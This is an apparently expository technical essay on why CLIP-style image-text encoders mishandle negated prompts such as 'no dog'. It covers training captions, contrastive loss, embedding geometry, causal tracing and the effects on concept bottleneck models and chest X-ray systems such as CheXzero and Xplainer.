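The ranking only has to reverse between photographs with the concept and photographs without it. Among birds without red heads, the one that scores lowest for "a red head" need not score highest for "no red head", since they all lack it equally. The AUC only compares photographs across the two groups, so the order within each group doesn't affect it. A correlation between the two complete rankings would penalise the encoder for irrelevant differences in that order.

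With 50 photographs in each group, an AUC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.11. Label-free CBM's list for birds has 211 concepts. In a list that long, about five useless negated prompts would fall below 0.39 by chance. A concept that barely passes should get a second test on new photographs before anyone relies on its negated prompt.

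## Why "no dog" is placed near "dog"

An encoder can fail this test for several reasons, each needing a different fix. Its training captions may seldom mention anything absent, in which case better captions could help. The training loss may favor an encoder that represents the objects in a caption and ignores "no", whatever the captions contain. A single vector may be unable to express "no dog", and then more training would not help. Finally, the text encoder may represent "no" but not carry it into the score in a useful form, so it could be recovered without retraining the model.

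### Few captions describe an absence

Park and colleagues counted captions containing negation words such as "no", "not" and "without" in three public image-text datasets used to train OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

| Collection | Captions | Captions with a negation word | Share of captions | Share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 414 million | 2.91 million | 0.70% | 0.08% |
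| DataComp-1B | 1.38 billion | 10.4 million | 0.75% | 0.09% |
| LAION-2B | 2.08 billion | 19.3 million | 0.93% | 0.10% |

At the LAION-400M rate, a batch of 32,768 pairs, the size used for the original CLIP, would contain about 230 captions with a negation word. The model probably learns nothing about absence in pictures from many of them. Park and colleagues show four examples from LAION-400M, including a rib recipe with a promise that the cook will not fail and instructions for changing a car battery without losing the settings. They don't count how many captions are like this, so the share that describes a visible absence is unknown. The counts also leave out absences expressed without a negation word, such as "an empty street" or "a bald man", which an encoder can learn like any other description.

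LAION-400M has 2.91 million negated captions, more than ten times the 229,000 generated pairs that Park and colleagues used to improve CLIP's results on negation. But the generated captions described their images accurately and weren't diluted by 411 million captions without negation. The relevance of negated captions and their share of the data therefore probably matter more than their number.

Alhamoud and colleagues tested the data explanation more directly by fine-tuning CLIP on the same images with the same loss but different captions. The model correctly answered 34.7% of NegBench's multiple-choice questions on COCO after training on ordinary captions, and 47.3% after training on captions that also mentioned a plausible absent object. The captions must have caused the improvement, although some of it may come from familiar phrasing, since the same language model helped write the training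 captions and the test questions.

In a similar control by Park and colleagues, negation accounted for less of the improvement. They fine-tuned the smallest CLIP model on one set of images, first with the original captions and then with negated versions. Accuracy on NegRefCOCOg rose from 57.7% to 60.5% with the original captions and to 64.1% with the negated ones, so the original captions alone produced about 43% of the gain. For the other three CLIP models, that share was between 23% and 48%. The image encoder was fixed in all of these experiments, so the gains came from better text vectors, and at least part of the original failure lies in the text encoder.

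### What the training loss rewards

Learning to represent negation lowers the loss very little, even on the captions that contain it. Suppose 2% of the images in a batch show a dog. An encoder that represents "dog" correctly can narrow a caption's matches to that 2%, which lowers the loss for the caption by $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$. An encoder that represents "no dog" correctly can rule out only that 2%, which lowers the loss by $-\ln 0.98 \approx 0.02$, about 1/200 as much.

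Mentioning an absence lowers the loss more when the absence is unexpected. If four out of five kitchens in the batch have a fridge, "a kitchen with no fridge" narrows the candidates to a fifth of the kitchens and lowers the loss by about 1.6. But this only happens if the batch contains several kitchens and the caption writer thought the missing fridge worth mentioning.

Ignoring "no" also adds very little to the training loss. Sammani and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on CLIP as a "bag of words" model, point out that a batch rarely contains two captions with the same content but different structure, such as "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". If an encoder gives these two captions the same vector and only one of them is in the batch, the loss for that caption and its image can still fall almost to zero. If both are in the batch, they get equal probability for any image,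 so the correct caption gets at most half, and the loss for the two images averages at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. In a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs, two such captions raise the average loss by only about 0.00004.

Some of SigLIP's results are consistent with this explanation. Its loss treats each image-caption pair separately, but its wrong captions come from other photographs in the batch, as CLIP's do. Alhamoud and colleagues found that SigLIP did no better than CLIP on NegBench's multiple-choice questions.

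Changing the loss does help. Alhamoud and colleagues added a second loss that trains the model to pick the correct caption for an image from four options, three of which are wrong about what is present or absent. Accuracy on the COCO questions rose from 47.3% to 54.4%. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the new loss came with new captions and uses the same multiple-choice format as the test.

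### What one vector can express

Better captions and a better loss can help only if some vector in the shared space can mean "no dog". Four invented photographs illustrate what such a vector has to do. All vectors in this example lie on a circle, so an angle specifies each one. The scene mostly determines a photograph's angle, and adding a dog moves it towards 90°, the angle of the vector for "a dog".

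| Photograph | Angle | Score for "a dog" at 90° | Score for "no dog" at 270° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach without a dog | 20° | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Beach with a dog | 40° | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| Kitchen with a dog | 140° | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| Kitchen without a dog | 160° | 0.34 | −0.34 |

The vector for "no dog" ranks both dog-free photographs above both photographs with a dog only if it lies between 260° and 280°, almost opposite "a dog". It is then more than 90° from both dog-free photographs. The dog-free beach scores 0.34 with "a dog" and −0.34 with "no dog", so the model would match it to "a dog" if given only those two texts.

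Matching dog-free scenes of different kinds pulls the vector the other way. The differences between the dog-free beach and the dog-free kitchen cancel out, so the direction with the highest average score for the two scenes is 90°, the same direction as "a dog". A "no dog" vector there would fit both scenes equally well, but it would rank the photographs with dogs first.

A third dimension removes this conflict. Suppose each photograph has a component of 0.8 in a direction that all photographs share, and its components in the original plane shrink to 0.6 of their length. We can then choose text vectors so that "a dog" scores 0.79 for the photographs with dogs and 0.64 for the others, while "no dog" scores 0.70 and 0.74 respectively. Both the ranking and the choice of text are now correct. The two-dimensional example shows how training can pull a vector to the wrong place, but it doesn't prove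 that no right place exists in CLIP's space, which has several hundred dimensions.

If "a dog" ranks photographs with dogs above those without, the embedding space also contains a vector that would work for "no dog", at least for ranking. The vector opposite to "a dog" gives every photograph the negative of its score for "a dog", so it ranks photographs without dogs exactly as well as "a dog" ranks photographs with them. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) measured how well CLIP's affirmative scores separate web images with and without a named object, and found an AUC of about 0.90. Their labels came from an object detector, and they didn't restrict the comparison to similar scenes, so the figure may not apply to a bird's breast or beak. For whole objects, though, it indicates that the space contains useful vectors for absence, even if the text encoder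 doesn't produce them.

Such a vector can't come from adding the same "negation" vector $\delta$ to every text. Let photograph $D$ show only a dog and photograph $C$ only a cat, and suppose the affirmative prompts rank both correctly. For "no dog" to rank $C$ first and "no cat" to rank $D$ first, two conditions must hold:

$$\langle C-D,\delta\rangle > S(D,\text{"dog"})-S(C,\text{"dog"}) > 0,$$

$$\langle D-C,\delta\rangle > S(C,\text{"cat"})-S(D,\text{"cat"}) > 0.$$

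The two expressions on the left are negatives of each other, so they can't both be positive. Scaling the text vectors back to length 1 doesn't change this, since it keeps the images in the same order. The encoder has to move "dog" away from dogs and "cat" away from cats, so the effect of "no" must depend on the word it negates.

Published impossibility proofs require more of a model than correct ranking. *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (2023) proves that no "CLIP-like" model can respect basic descriptions, negation, "or" and "and" at once. It defines such a model as giving exactly 1 to a true description and exactly −1 to a description whose negation is true. If these values are cosines, two photographs are enough to produce a contradiction. A photograph with a dog and a cat would need the same vector as both "a dog" and "a cat", so the two texts would share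 a vector. A photograph with a dog and no cat would then need a vector both identical and opposite to that shared one. A concept bottleneck doesn't need such extreme values, so the proof doesn't rule out a useful score for "no dog".

Kang, Song and colleagues make a broader geometric argument in *Is CLIP Ideal? No. Can We Fix It? Yes!* (2025). As Sammani and colleagues summarise it, models with one vector per image and one per text can't reliably handle basic matching, attribute binding (which property belongs to which object), spatial relations and negation all at once. This leaves open how well such a model could handle negation if it didn't have to handle all of the other three.

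Kang and colleagues propose replacing the single similarity with a score computed from image patches. Pokhrel and colleagues compare this method with ordinary CLIP on NegBench's COCO questions. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 68.0% when the correct answer combined a present and an absent object, but stayed at 6.6% when the correct answer was only a negation. A richer score thus seems to help with questions about several objects, while the pure negation "no dog" needs a different fix.

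### What plots of the text vectors show

For each object, Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirmative captions, such as "This image includes A", and 24 negated ones, such as "This image lacks A". They plotted the captions' text vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

For CLIP and NegCLIP, the affirmative and negated captions overlap. Alhamoud and colleagues interpret this as a sign that both models process a caption as a bag of words and ignore "not". CoN-CLIP separates the two groups, but the negated captions of all objects collapse towards a single point. "No dog" and "no cat" therefore have nearly the same vector and rank any set of photographs in nearly the same order. Sammani and colleagues saw the same collapse in retrieval, where CoN-CLIP gave negated queries lower scores than any query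 without a negation.

Alhamoud and colleagues attribute the collapse to CoN-CLIP's training captions, which followed a single template. If so, a model can learn to recognise the form of a negated sentence without learning what the sentence denies. Adding more negated captions would not fix this unless their form also varied.

Alhamoud and colleagues also plotted captions that affirm one object and deny another, such as "flowers but not cats". The embeddings of these captions collapsed together in CLIP. NegCLIP separated them better, even though it does poorly on questions with such answers. They suggest that NegCLIP's text encoder may represent sentence structure in a way that doesn't align with the image vectors.

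For comparison, Alhamoud and colleagues included a Sentence Transformer, a model trained only on text. Its vectors separate along one axis for the object and another for negation, which they call ideal. This arrangement is good for telling sentences apart, but it would fail for scoring images if negation shifted the vector for every object in the same way, because no single shift can make both "no dog" and "no cat" rank photographs correctly.

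Overlap in a PCA plot is also weak evidence that two groups of vectors are the same. The plot shows only the directions in which the vectors vary most, so it can miss a small but consistent difference between the groups. For example, two vectors of length 1 that are 0.1 apart have a cosine of 0.995, which most people would call nearly identical. But if two groups of captions are centred on those vectors and vary along the line between them with a standard deviation of 0.02, a cut-off at the midpoint classifies more than 99% of the captions correctly. Sammani and colleagues' own plot, which used 197 samples and three dimensions, shows the original and negated captions as partly separable.

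### Following "no" through the text encoder

If CLIP discarded the word "no", the word's effect would disappear somewhere in the text encoder. Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, looked for that effect with causal tracing, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They used VALSE sentence pairs such as "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes", adding "some" where necessary to make the sentences equally long.

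They first ran the negated sentence $T_{\text{no}}$ and recorded the internal values for each word at each of the encoder's 12 layers. They then ran the affirmative sentence $T$, but replaced the values at one layer $l$ and one word position $p$ with those from the negated sentence. The effect of the replacement is

$$\text{effect}(l,p)=\frac{S(I,T)-S_{l,p}(I,T)}{S(I,T)-S(I,T_{\text{no}})},$$

where $S_{l,p}$ is the score after the replacement. A value of 1 means that changing this one position has the same effect on the score as changing the whole sentence.

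Up to layer 3, nearly all of the effect was at the position of "no". At layer 4, the effect there dropped sharply and moved to the last two positions, the full stop and the end-of-text marker. In the middle layers, no single position accounted for more than 60% of the effect. From layer 8 on, it was concentrated at the last position, which CLIP uses to form the text vector.

The behavior of the attention heads fits this account. Only 8% of them attended noticeably more to "no" than to the word in the same position in the affirmative sentence, and most of these were in the early layers. The most selective head, in layer 4, carried information from "no" to the second-to-last position. Quantmeyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in 554 sentences from another dataset.

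The tracing covers only the 153 of 490 pairs that CLIP classified correctly by a clear margin, so it shows one path that information about "no" can take through the model but doesn't explain CLIP's failures. The attention analysis included all pairs and found the same patterns in correct and incorrect cases. This makes it unlikely that CLIP fails because those heads miss "no", but it doesn't explain the failures either.

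Some of the failures may occur because CLIP doesn't detect the object in the image. It was right on 69% of the pairs overall, and on 85% of those in which the object filled at least a tenth of the image. When CLIP chooses "There are no giraffes" for a photograph with a tiny giraffe, we can't tell whether it misinterpreted the sentence or failed to detect the animal.

Sammani and colleagues tested how easily negation can be detected in the encoder. They took 4,000 COCO captions, had a language model negate each one in varied wording, and recorded CLIP's internal state at the end-of-text marker. They then trained a linear classifier, which draws a single flat boundary between two groups, to separate the originals from the negated versions. At layer 4, it classified at least 99% of unseen captions correctly for all three sizes of CLIP tested. Accuracy was higher in the middle layers than in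 the early or late ones.

This rules out the simplest version of the bag-of-words explanation, in which "no" has no effect on the embedding. But a classifier can reach 99% just by detecting a word such as "no" or "without" in the caption, even if it has no information about what that word negates. A harder and more relevant test would be to distinguish "a dog but no cat" from "a cat but no dog", which contain the same words.

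*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports that a classifier could detect "not" almost perfectly in the early layers of ordinary language models, but experiments that changed internal values pointed to attention in the middle layers as the cause of the models' behaviour. Being able to detect a word in a layer doesn't show that the model uses it there. Sammani and colleagues also have some causal evidence, since shifting CLIP's internal states along their classifier's direction improved retrieval. Later layers can process this shift differently for "dog" and "cat", so the argument against adding one vector to every finished text vector doesn't apply to most of this intervention.

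*What CLIP Knows but Cannot Say* (2026), by Lu, Chen and Chaterji, also uses CLIP's intermediate layers. According to Pokhrel and colleagues, its method, PeakPatch, leaves CLIP unchanged and corrects the scores using intermediate representations and a small additional network. PeakPatch's accuracy on NegBench's purely negated COCO answers was 63.2%, compared with 6.6% for CLIP. The large gain suggests that the intermediate layers contain useful information that the ordinary score doesn't capture, though the additional network may account for part of the gain.

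### Which explanation fits best

The evidence best supports the view that CLIP fails to connect "no" with image vectors correctly. The word affects CLIP's text encoder, and for many whole objects, the score for a prompt such as "dog" already separates images that contain the object from images that don't. CLIP mainly lacks a text vector that reverses this ranking for the named object, so that "no dog" scores higher on images without dogs than on images with them.

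Training data and the loss probably both contribute, and the fine-tuning results can't separate their effects. Adding captions with "no fridge" gives the model more examples of negation, but it also changes which captions compete in a batch. A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same negated captions, but put each caption in the same batch as its affirmative counterpart for only one model. Equal improvement in both models would mean the captions were the main cause. If only the model trained with paired captions improved, collecting more negated captions would help little without changing the batches or the loss.

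The geometry of a single vector may still limit how well a model represents long descriptions with several objects and relations. It is a less convincing explanation for failures on short prompts such as "no dog", because reversing the vector for "dog" already ranks images correctly if the "dog" prompt works. Affirmative prompts often didn't work in the within-class tests of bird parts, so reversing their vectors wouldn't help there.

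## Putting negated text into a bottleneck

A text encoder's poor handling of negation can affect a concept bottleneck only if the encoder receives negated text. If every concept in the list is affirmative, CLIP's failure on the negated questions in NegBench is irrelevant. The bottleneck's output can still wrongly indicate absence for other reasons, such as the concept hallucination that Kazmierczak and colleagues measured using only affirmative prompts.

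The encoder's failure on negation matters once a bottleneck contains negated text. A language model may write a negated phrase into the concept list, a designer may add "no X" to get a score for absence, or a system may compare the scores for "X" and "no X", as several medical systems do. There seems to be no published study of what negated concepts do inside a concept bottleneck, so the account of concept lists and weights below is inferred from how Label-free CBM works, and the measurements come from related tasks.

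### Negated phrases in a generated list

A language model might write "no tail" when describing a guinea pig, or "without stripes" when explaining how a horse differs from a zebra. The GPT-3 concepts that Oikarinen and colleagues print are all affirmative, perhaps because both examples in their prompt list only features that are present. But none of their five filters checks for negation words, so a different language model or prompt could put such phrases on the concept list.

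If the list contains both "a tail" and "no tail", the duplicate filter, which has a cut-off of 0.9, may delete whichever comes second. On CIFAR-10 it removed true duplicates such as "a street", given "a road", but it also removed "a strong engine" because the list already had "an engine". One extra word is therefore not always enough for the filter to keep both concepts.

If "no tail" stays in the concept set and the encoder ignores "no", images with tails get the highest scores for the concept. The later filters won't catch this, because they check whether some images score highly and whether the concept layer can reproduce CLIP's scores, and "no tail" passes both checks just as "a tail" would. The final layer may then give "no tail" a positive weight for "horse", and the explanation for a horse with a visible tail would list "no tail" as a reason. Someone who noticed the mistake and lowered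 the "no tail" activation would make the correct class less likely.

*Rethinking Prompting Strategies for Multi-Label Recognition with Partial Annotations* (Rawlekar, Bhatnagar and Ahuja, 2024) compared "Photo of a dog" with "Not a photo of a dog", and did the same for the other 79 object names in COCO. The average cosine was 0.58 and the maximum was 0.69, both below 0.9, which suggests that the filter in Label-free CBM would keep both phrases. However, pairs like "Photo of a dog" and "Picture of a dog" averaged only 0.53, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have missed even these paraphrases, whereas the Label-free CBM filter did catch "a street" and "a road". That filter uses a different CLIP model and combines it with a sentence encoder, so its scores aren't comparable with these cosines.

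The relative distances are more informative. Adding "not" moved the text vector about as far as replacing "photo" with "picture". *Not Just What's There* (2026) found a similar pattern in a plot of CLIP's text vectors, where a sentence such as "there is a woman" lay close to its negation and far from sentences about other things. One has to compute the similarities for a particular list to find out which of its phrases the filter deletes.

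### How a surviving pair shares its weight

If both phrases survive, the final layer receives two activations. Take again the encoder that lowers every score by a fixed amount when it reads "no". Standardisation removes this difference, so "a tail" and "no tail" have the same target in training and should end up with nearly the same activation $z$. Their joint contribution to a class is

$$w_1 z + w_2 z = (w_1 + w_2)\,z,$$

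where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two weights. Only the sum affects the prediction, so the penalty on large weights determines how the layer divides it.

Suppose the best sum of the two weights for "cat" is 0.4. The main part of the penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, which gives 0.4 for both (0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0.2), but 0.8 for (0.6, −0.2). The smaller part grows with the squares of the weights, so for a given sum it is lowest when they are equal. Training should therefore set each weight to about 0.2, and the explanation for a cat would list both "a tail" and "no tail" as reasons for "cat". A reader would recognise this as nonsense, but would be more easily misled if the chart had room for only one of them and showed "no tail".

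Real encoders do react to "no" a little, so the two activations won't be exact copies. If their correlation is 0.95, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-0.95)} \approx 0.32$. This difference could contain useful information about absence, since Sammani and colleagues improved retrieval by steering CLIP along a direction for negation. To use it, the final layer needs two weights with opposite signs. Oikarinen and colleagues report that their largest weights are usually between 0.5 and 1. With weights of 1 and −1, the pair's contribution would have a standard deviation of only 0.32, compared with 1 for a single concept with a weight of 1, and the main penalty would be twice as high. For the same effect on the prediction, the difference therefore incurs about six times the penalty of an ordinary concept, so the layer will make little use of it unless it is unusually informative.

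If the encoder handled "no" correctly, the activations for "a tail" and "no tail" would be clearly negatively correlated, and their weights would tend to have opposite signs. An auditor can therefore check for this problem without labels by computing the correlation over the training images. A value near 1 means that "no tail" duplicates "a tail".

The final layer doesn't need the negated concept, because a negative weight on "a tail" already makes a missing tail count in favour of "guinea pig". The simplest precaution is to search the concept list for words such as "no", "not" and "without" before training and replace each negated phrase with its affirmative version.

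### Adding "no X" as a score for absence

A designer who distrusts the "NOT" display might add "no rosy breast" as a separate concept and treat a high score as evidence of absence. If the encoder ignores "no", this is worse than having no score for absence, because images that show a rosy breast will score highest.

*Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024), which introduced CoN-CLIP, replaces the prompt for every class with a negated one and measures how far classification accuracy falls. If the encoder handled negation correctly, the correct class would get a low score and accuracy would fall sharply. For CLIP, the average difference in accuracy was only 0.98%, so the negated class names worked almost as well as the ordinary ones.

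For CoN-CLIP the difference was 62.03%, which the paper takes as evidence that the model correctly rejects negated prompts. But accuracy would also fall sharply if all negated prompts had nearly the same vector, as they appear to in CoN-CLIP. A large fall in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that "no X" is a usable score for absence.

Rawlekar and colleagues came closer to testing such a score, in a task called multi-label recognition. The model has to find every object in an image, and the training labels are incomplete. An earlier method, DualCoOp, learns two prompts for each object, one for its presence and one for its absence. In a learned prompt, trainable vectors take the place of the words around the object's name, and the text encoder processes them like ordinary words. Rawlekar and colleagues compared this method with three others:

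- PositiveCoOp keeps the learned prompt for presence, but learns the vector for absence directly in the shared space, without the text encoder.
- NegativeCoOp keeps the learned prompt for absence and learns the vector for presence directly.
- The baseline uses only CLIP's image encoder and a linear layer.

The table gives the mean average precision, averaged over training sets with between 10% and 90% of the labels.

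| Method | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|
| PositiveCoOp | 83.2% | 93.6% |
| DualCoOp | 81.9% | 93.2% |
| Baseline without text | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| NegativeCoOp | 81.6% | 90.8% |

PositiveCoOp and DualCoOp differ only in how they obtain the vector for absence, so they give the cleanest comparison. Bypassing the text encoder for that vector improved the result by 1.3 points on COCO and 0.4 on VOC2007. NegativeCoOp did worse than the baseline that uses no text, so using the text encoder for the absence prompt appears to have hurt performance.

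The differences are small, partly because all four methods learn from labels and can compensate for a poor starting point. A designer who types "no rosy breast" into a label-free bottleneck has no such correction. The prompts in this experiment were also learned rather than written by hand, and they described whole objects. Still, the result fits the argument that CLIP's shared space contains useful vectors for absence that its text encoder doesn't produce. Rawlekar and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image matched hand-written prompts, and found that the positive and negative prompts for an object both matched the region containing it.

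### Paired prompts in chest X-rays

Oikarinen and colleagues advise against using their own method on medical datasets that need specialist knowledge and have concept labels, because it works best where CLIP performs well. Medical researchers have instead trained CLIP-style models on X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. These reports often mention what is absent, which captions on the web rarely do.

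Learning "no" also reduces the training loss more for such a model. If 30% of the X-rays in a batch show fluid around the lungs, understanding the "no" in a report of "no fluid" can lower the loss on that report by $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$, compared with about 0.02 for "no dog" in the earlier example.

*Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) introduced CheXzero, the best-known system that compares a prompt with its negation. CheXzero is OpenAI's CLIP trained further on 377,110 chest X-rays, each paired with the summary section of its report. To test for a condition such as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), it scores the X-ray against "consolidation" and "no consolidation". A softmax turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and CheXzero uses the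 first as the probability that the condition is present.

CLIP usually applies a softmax across all the classes, so raising the probability of one condition would lower the probabilities of the others. That makes little sense for X-rays, because a patient can have several conditions at once. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) credits CheXzero with formalising the comparison of positive and negative prompts for diagnosis without disease labels.

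CheXzero averaged an AUC of 0.889 across five conditions on 500 X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Its yes-or-no decisions were about as good as three radiologists' decisions. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference labels and 0 for guessing, averaged 0.523 for CheXzero and 0.530 for the radiologists. These figures show that the complete system works, but they don't show how much the "no" prompts contribute.

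*Xplainer* provides that comparison and also resembles a concept bottleneck more closely. Pellegrini, Keicher and colleagues (2023), in *Xplainer*, had ChatGPT list the signs that a radiologist would look for in each disease, and an experienced radiologist corrected the list. For every sign, they computed a probability from a positive and a negated prompt, using BioViL, a CLIP-style model trained on radiology reports. The score for a disease $p$ with $N$ signs is

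$$\text{score}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(o_i),$$

where $P(o_i)$ is the probability of sign $i$. The image can affect the diagnosis only through these probabilities, as in a bottleneck, but there is no trained final layer.

In this design, a wrong claim of absence directly affects the diagnosis. If all five signs of a disease have a probability of 0.6, their geometric mean is 0.6. If the model wrongly gives one of them 0.1, the mean falls to 0.42. Pellegrini and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes all signs appear together and matter equally, which isn't always true.

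They compared several kinds of prompts on CheXpert's validation set of 200 patients:

| Prompts | AUC for the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Sign only, without a negated prompt | 58.65% |
| Sign and its negation | 77.00% |
| The same, with "indicating" and the name of the disease | 84.35% |
| The same, starting with "There is" or "There are" | 84.92% |
| Name of the disease and its negation, without signs | 76.14% |

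Adding the negated prompt raised the AUC by more than 18 points. This is good evidence that paired prompts can help in an encoder trained on reports, but weaker evidence that the encoder captures the meaning of "no", because subtracting any second score can remove image differences unrelated to the sign, such as exposure. A control that paired each sign with a neutral text, such as "a chest X-ray", would show how much of the gain depends on the negation.

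The next improvement in the table has a drawback if the signs are meant to explain the diagnosis, because a prompt such as "There is lung opacity indicating pneumonia" names the disease that the sign is supposed to help diagnose. Its score may therefore reflect how well the image matches pneumonia in general rather than whether it shows opacity. The AUCs also measure diagnosis, so they don't show how often "no lung opacity" was correct.

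In one false positive, Xplainer detected an air bronchogram, a pattern of air-filled airways within consolidated lung, but no consolidation. A radiologist can reject this combination immediately. Pellegrini and colleagues rightly present this as an advantage of showing the signs, but the contradiction also means that at least one of the two probabilities was wrong.

Some medical prompts combine a negation with a positive description. *Improving Medical Multi-modal Contrastive Learning with Expert Annotations* (2024) describes a healthy X-ray as "Chest radiograph with normal findings, no signs of pneumonia". An encoder could match this text to healthy X-rays through "normal findings" even if it ignored the "no", so success with such a prompt doesn't show that "no pneumonia" alone would work.

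### What the softmax does with small differences

The probability in a paired comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t\,[S(I,\text{"X"})-S(I,\text{"no X"})]}}.$$

Here $t$ is the scale that multiplies the cosines. The following cosines are invented, with $t = 100$:

| Image | "X" | "no X" | Difference | Probability of presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
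| X present | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.005 | 0.62 |
| X absent | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.55 |

Both probabilities are above one half, so a system that picks the more likely text would call X present in both images. Here an image without X gets 0.55, which might look like uncertainty. Raising the scale doesn't help, because at $t = 1{,}000$ the probabilities would be 0.99 and 0.88, and the false claim of presence would look more confident.

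The images are still in the correct order, however, so a threshold chosen for this concept can separate them. At a threshold of 0.59, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.0036, the concept counts as present in the first image and absent in the second. Tiu and colleagues set thresholds this way for CheXzero, which learned without disease labels. For each condition, they chose the threshold that gave the best Matthews correlation coefficient on labelled validation images. They list the need for such labels as a limitation.

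A threshold can correct for a preference for "X" that is about equally strong in every image, but it can't separate images that all get the same probability. If the encoder always scores "no X" exactly 0.005 lower than "X", for example, every image gets a probability of 0.62. A threshold chosen at one hospital may also fail at another if the X-ray machines or the patients differ.

Even when the order is correct, the pair may work less well than the affirmative prompt alone. In the example, the scores for "X" differ by 0.040 between the two images, but the paired differences differ by only 0.003. Suppose each prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 among images with X and also among images without it. The pair then separates the two groups as well as "X" alone only if the two prompts' scores correlate above 0.997 within each group. At that correlation, the prompts share almost all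 their variation, and subtraction removes it. Xplainer's results suggest that subtraction can clearly help, but an auditor should compute the AUC with and without it on the same images before adopting it.

A designer who uses a pair in a label-free bottleneck should enter the difference between its two scores as a single concept rather than the two scores separately. Standardisation then enlarges the small difference, so the final layer no longer needs two large opposite weights to use it. The prediction also doesn't depend on the threshold of one half. A statement such as "X is absent" still needs a threshold, and the designer needs labelled images to choose a sound one.

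A paired softmax has no separate value for unknown status, since the probabilities of presence and absence must add up to 1. If another structure hides part of the lung, the model still produces a probability for that part. *Bi-MCQ* argues that reliable medical models need training that distinguishes presence, absence and uncertainty.

### Medical encoders on negated prompts

NegBench includes a test with chest X-rays from CheXpert. In the control task, the encoder chooses between two conditions, such as "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung). In the negation task, it chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Each task has 690 questions. Alhamoud and colleagues report that introducing negation reduced performance by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and by 33.2% for CONCH.

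These results are consistent with CheXzero's. Choosing the text with the higher score is the same as using a paired softmax with a fixed threshold of one half. An encoder that scores the "shows" text slightly higher for every image will do badly on this test, even if the differences between its two scores rank the X-rays well. CheXzero's AUC measures only that ranking. The drops show that the fixed threshold is unsafe for these two encoders. One would need their AUCs to know whether a threshold chosen for lung opacity would have prevented the drops.

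Part of the drop may also come from the images rather than the word "not", because telling one condition from another is a different visual problem from deciding whether one condition is present. CONCH is a model for pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, so its 33.2% on chest X-rays is weak evidence about radiology encoders. BioMedCLIP is more relevant, but it learned from images and captions in scientific publications instead of from radiologists' reports.

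Researchers are still working on training medical encoders to handle negation, as in *NAST* (2026). In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) worked with CheXagent, Stanford's chest X-ray model, and studied only pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. They used 230 frontal X-rays from a public collection for training and 70 for testing, and half of each set showed an effusion. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained only the text encoder, in two versions.

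CON1 CLIP uses the ordinary loss, which treats the captions of the other images in the batch as wrong for a given image. Because the data cover a single condition, a batch of 32 contains about 16 X-rays with an effusion and 16 without. Nearly every batch therefore contains opposite captions, which almost never happens in training on web images. CON2 CLIP makes the contrast explicit by giving each training example an X-ray and a prompt of the opposite kind. Its loss pulls each image towards its own prompt and pushes it away from the opposite one.

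Vu and Sheshappanavar then searched the test images with 99 prompts and checked the first ten results for each. The original model often returned X-rays with an effusion when the prompt excluded one. Accuracy on negated prompts and prompts that combine several statements rose by about 10% with CON1 and nearly 15% with CON2. It fell slightly on purely positive prompts, less with CON2 than with CON1.

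They also estimated how much the negation word contributed to the similarity score: 0.107 in the original model, 0.112 in CON1 and 0.127 in CON2. In plots of the text vectors, CON1 separated positive from negative prompts only when they followed a fixed format, while CON2 also separated freely worded ones. This suggests that CON1 partly learned the format, while training with explicit opposites carried over better to other wordings.

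The study has only 70 test images, so each search draws its ten results from 35 X-rays with an effusion and 35 without. It covers one collection and one condition, so it can't show whether the method works for others. Vu and Sheshappanavar acknowledge that the small dataset raises doubts about generalisation. It is also unclear how much radiology the starting model had seen, because the checkpoint they name is labelled LAION-2B, the general web collection.

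Their retrieval test does at least check whether "no effusion" ranks the right images first, which a bottleneck needs. The slight loss on positive prompts also matters, because the same text encoder produces the vectors for "effusion" and "no effusion". Anyone who replaces a bottleneck's encoder with such a version would have to audit the affirmative concepts again, including those that passed before.

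## Fine-tuning the encoder on negated captions

Someone who needs negated prompts can train the text encoder further on captions that mention absent things. A careful recipe has five steps: find things that are in each image and plausible things that aren't, check both against the image, write captions about them, choose a loss, and choose which layers to train. Some published methods skip steps. CoN-CLIP and HANCLIP, for example, negate something the original caption mentions and don't search for absent objects. These choices affect whether the model learns how "no" changes the meaning of the word it negates or only learns to recognise negated sentences.

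### CoN-CLIP, an early version

*Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* trains CoN-CLIP on data from CC-Neg, a set of 228,246 web images with captions. The language model PaLM-2 split each caption into a subject and the things said about it, then picked one of those things at random and negated it. For example, "A city street with colorful billboards" became "A city street without billboards", which is false because the picture shows billboards.

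To give the model images that fit the negated captions, the method adds a distractor image to each example. For "A building in the sunset", the distractor should show a building but no sunset. The loss averages three matching tasks:

- Match each image to its caption, with all the negated captions in the batch as additional wrong answers.
- Match each caption to its image, with the distractors as additional wrong answers.
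- Match each distractor to its negated caption.

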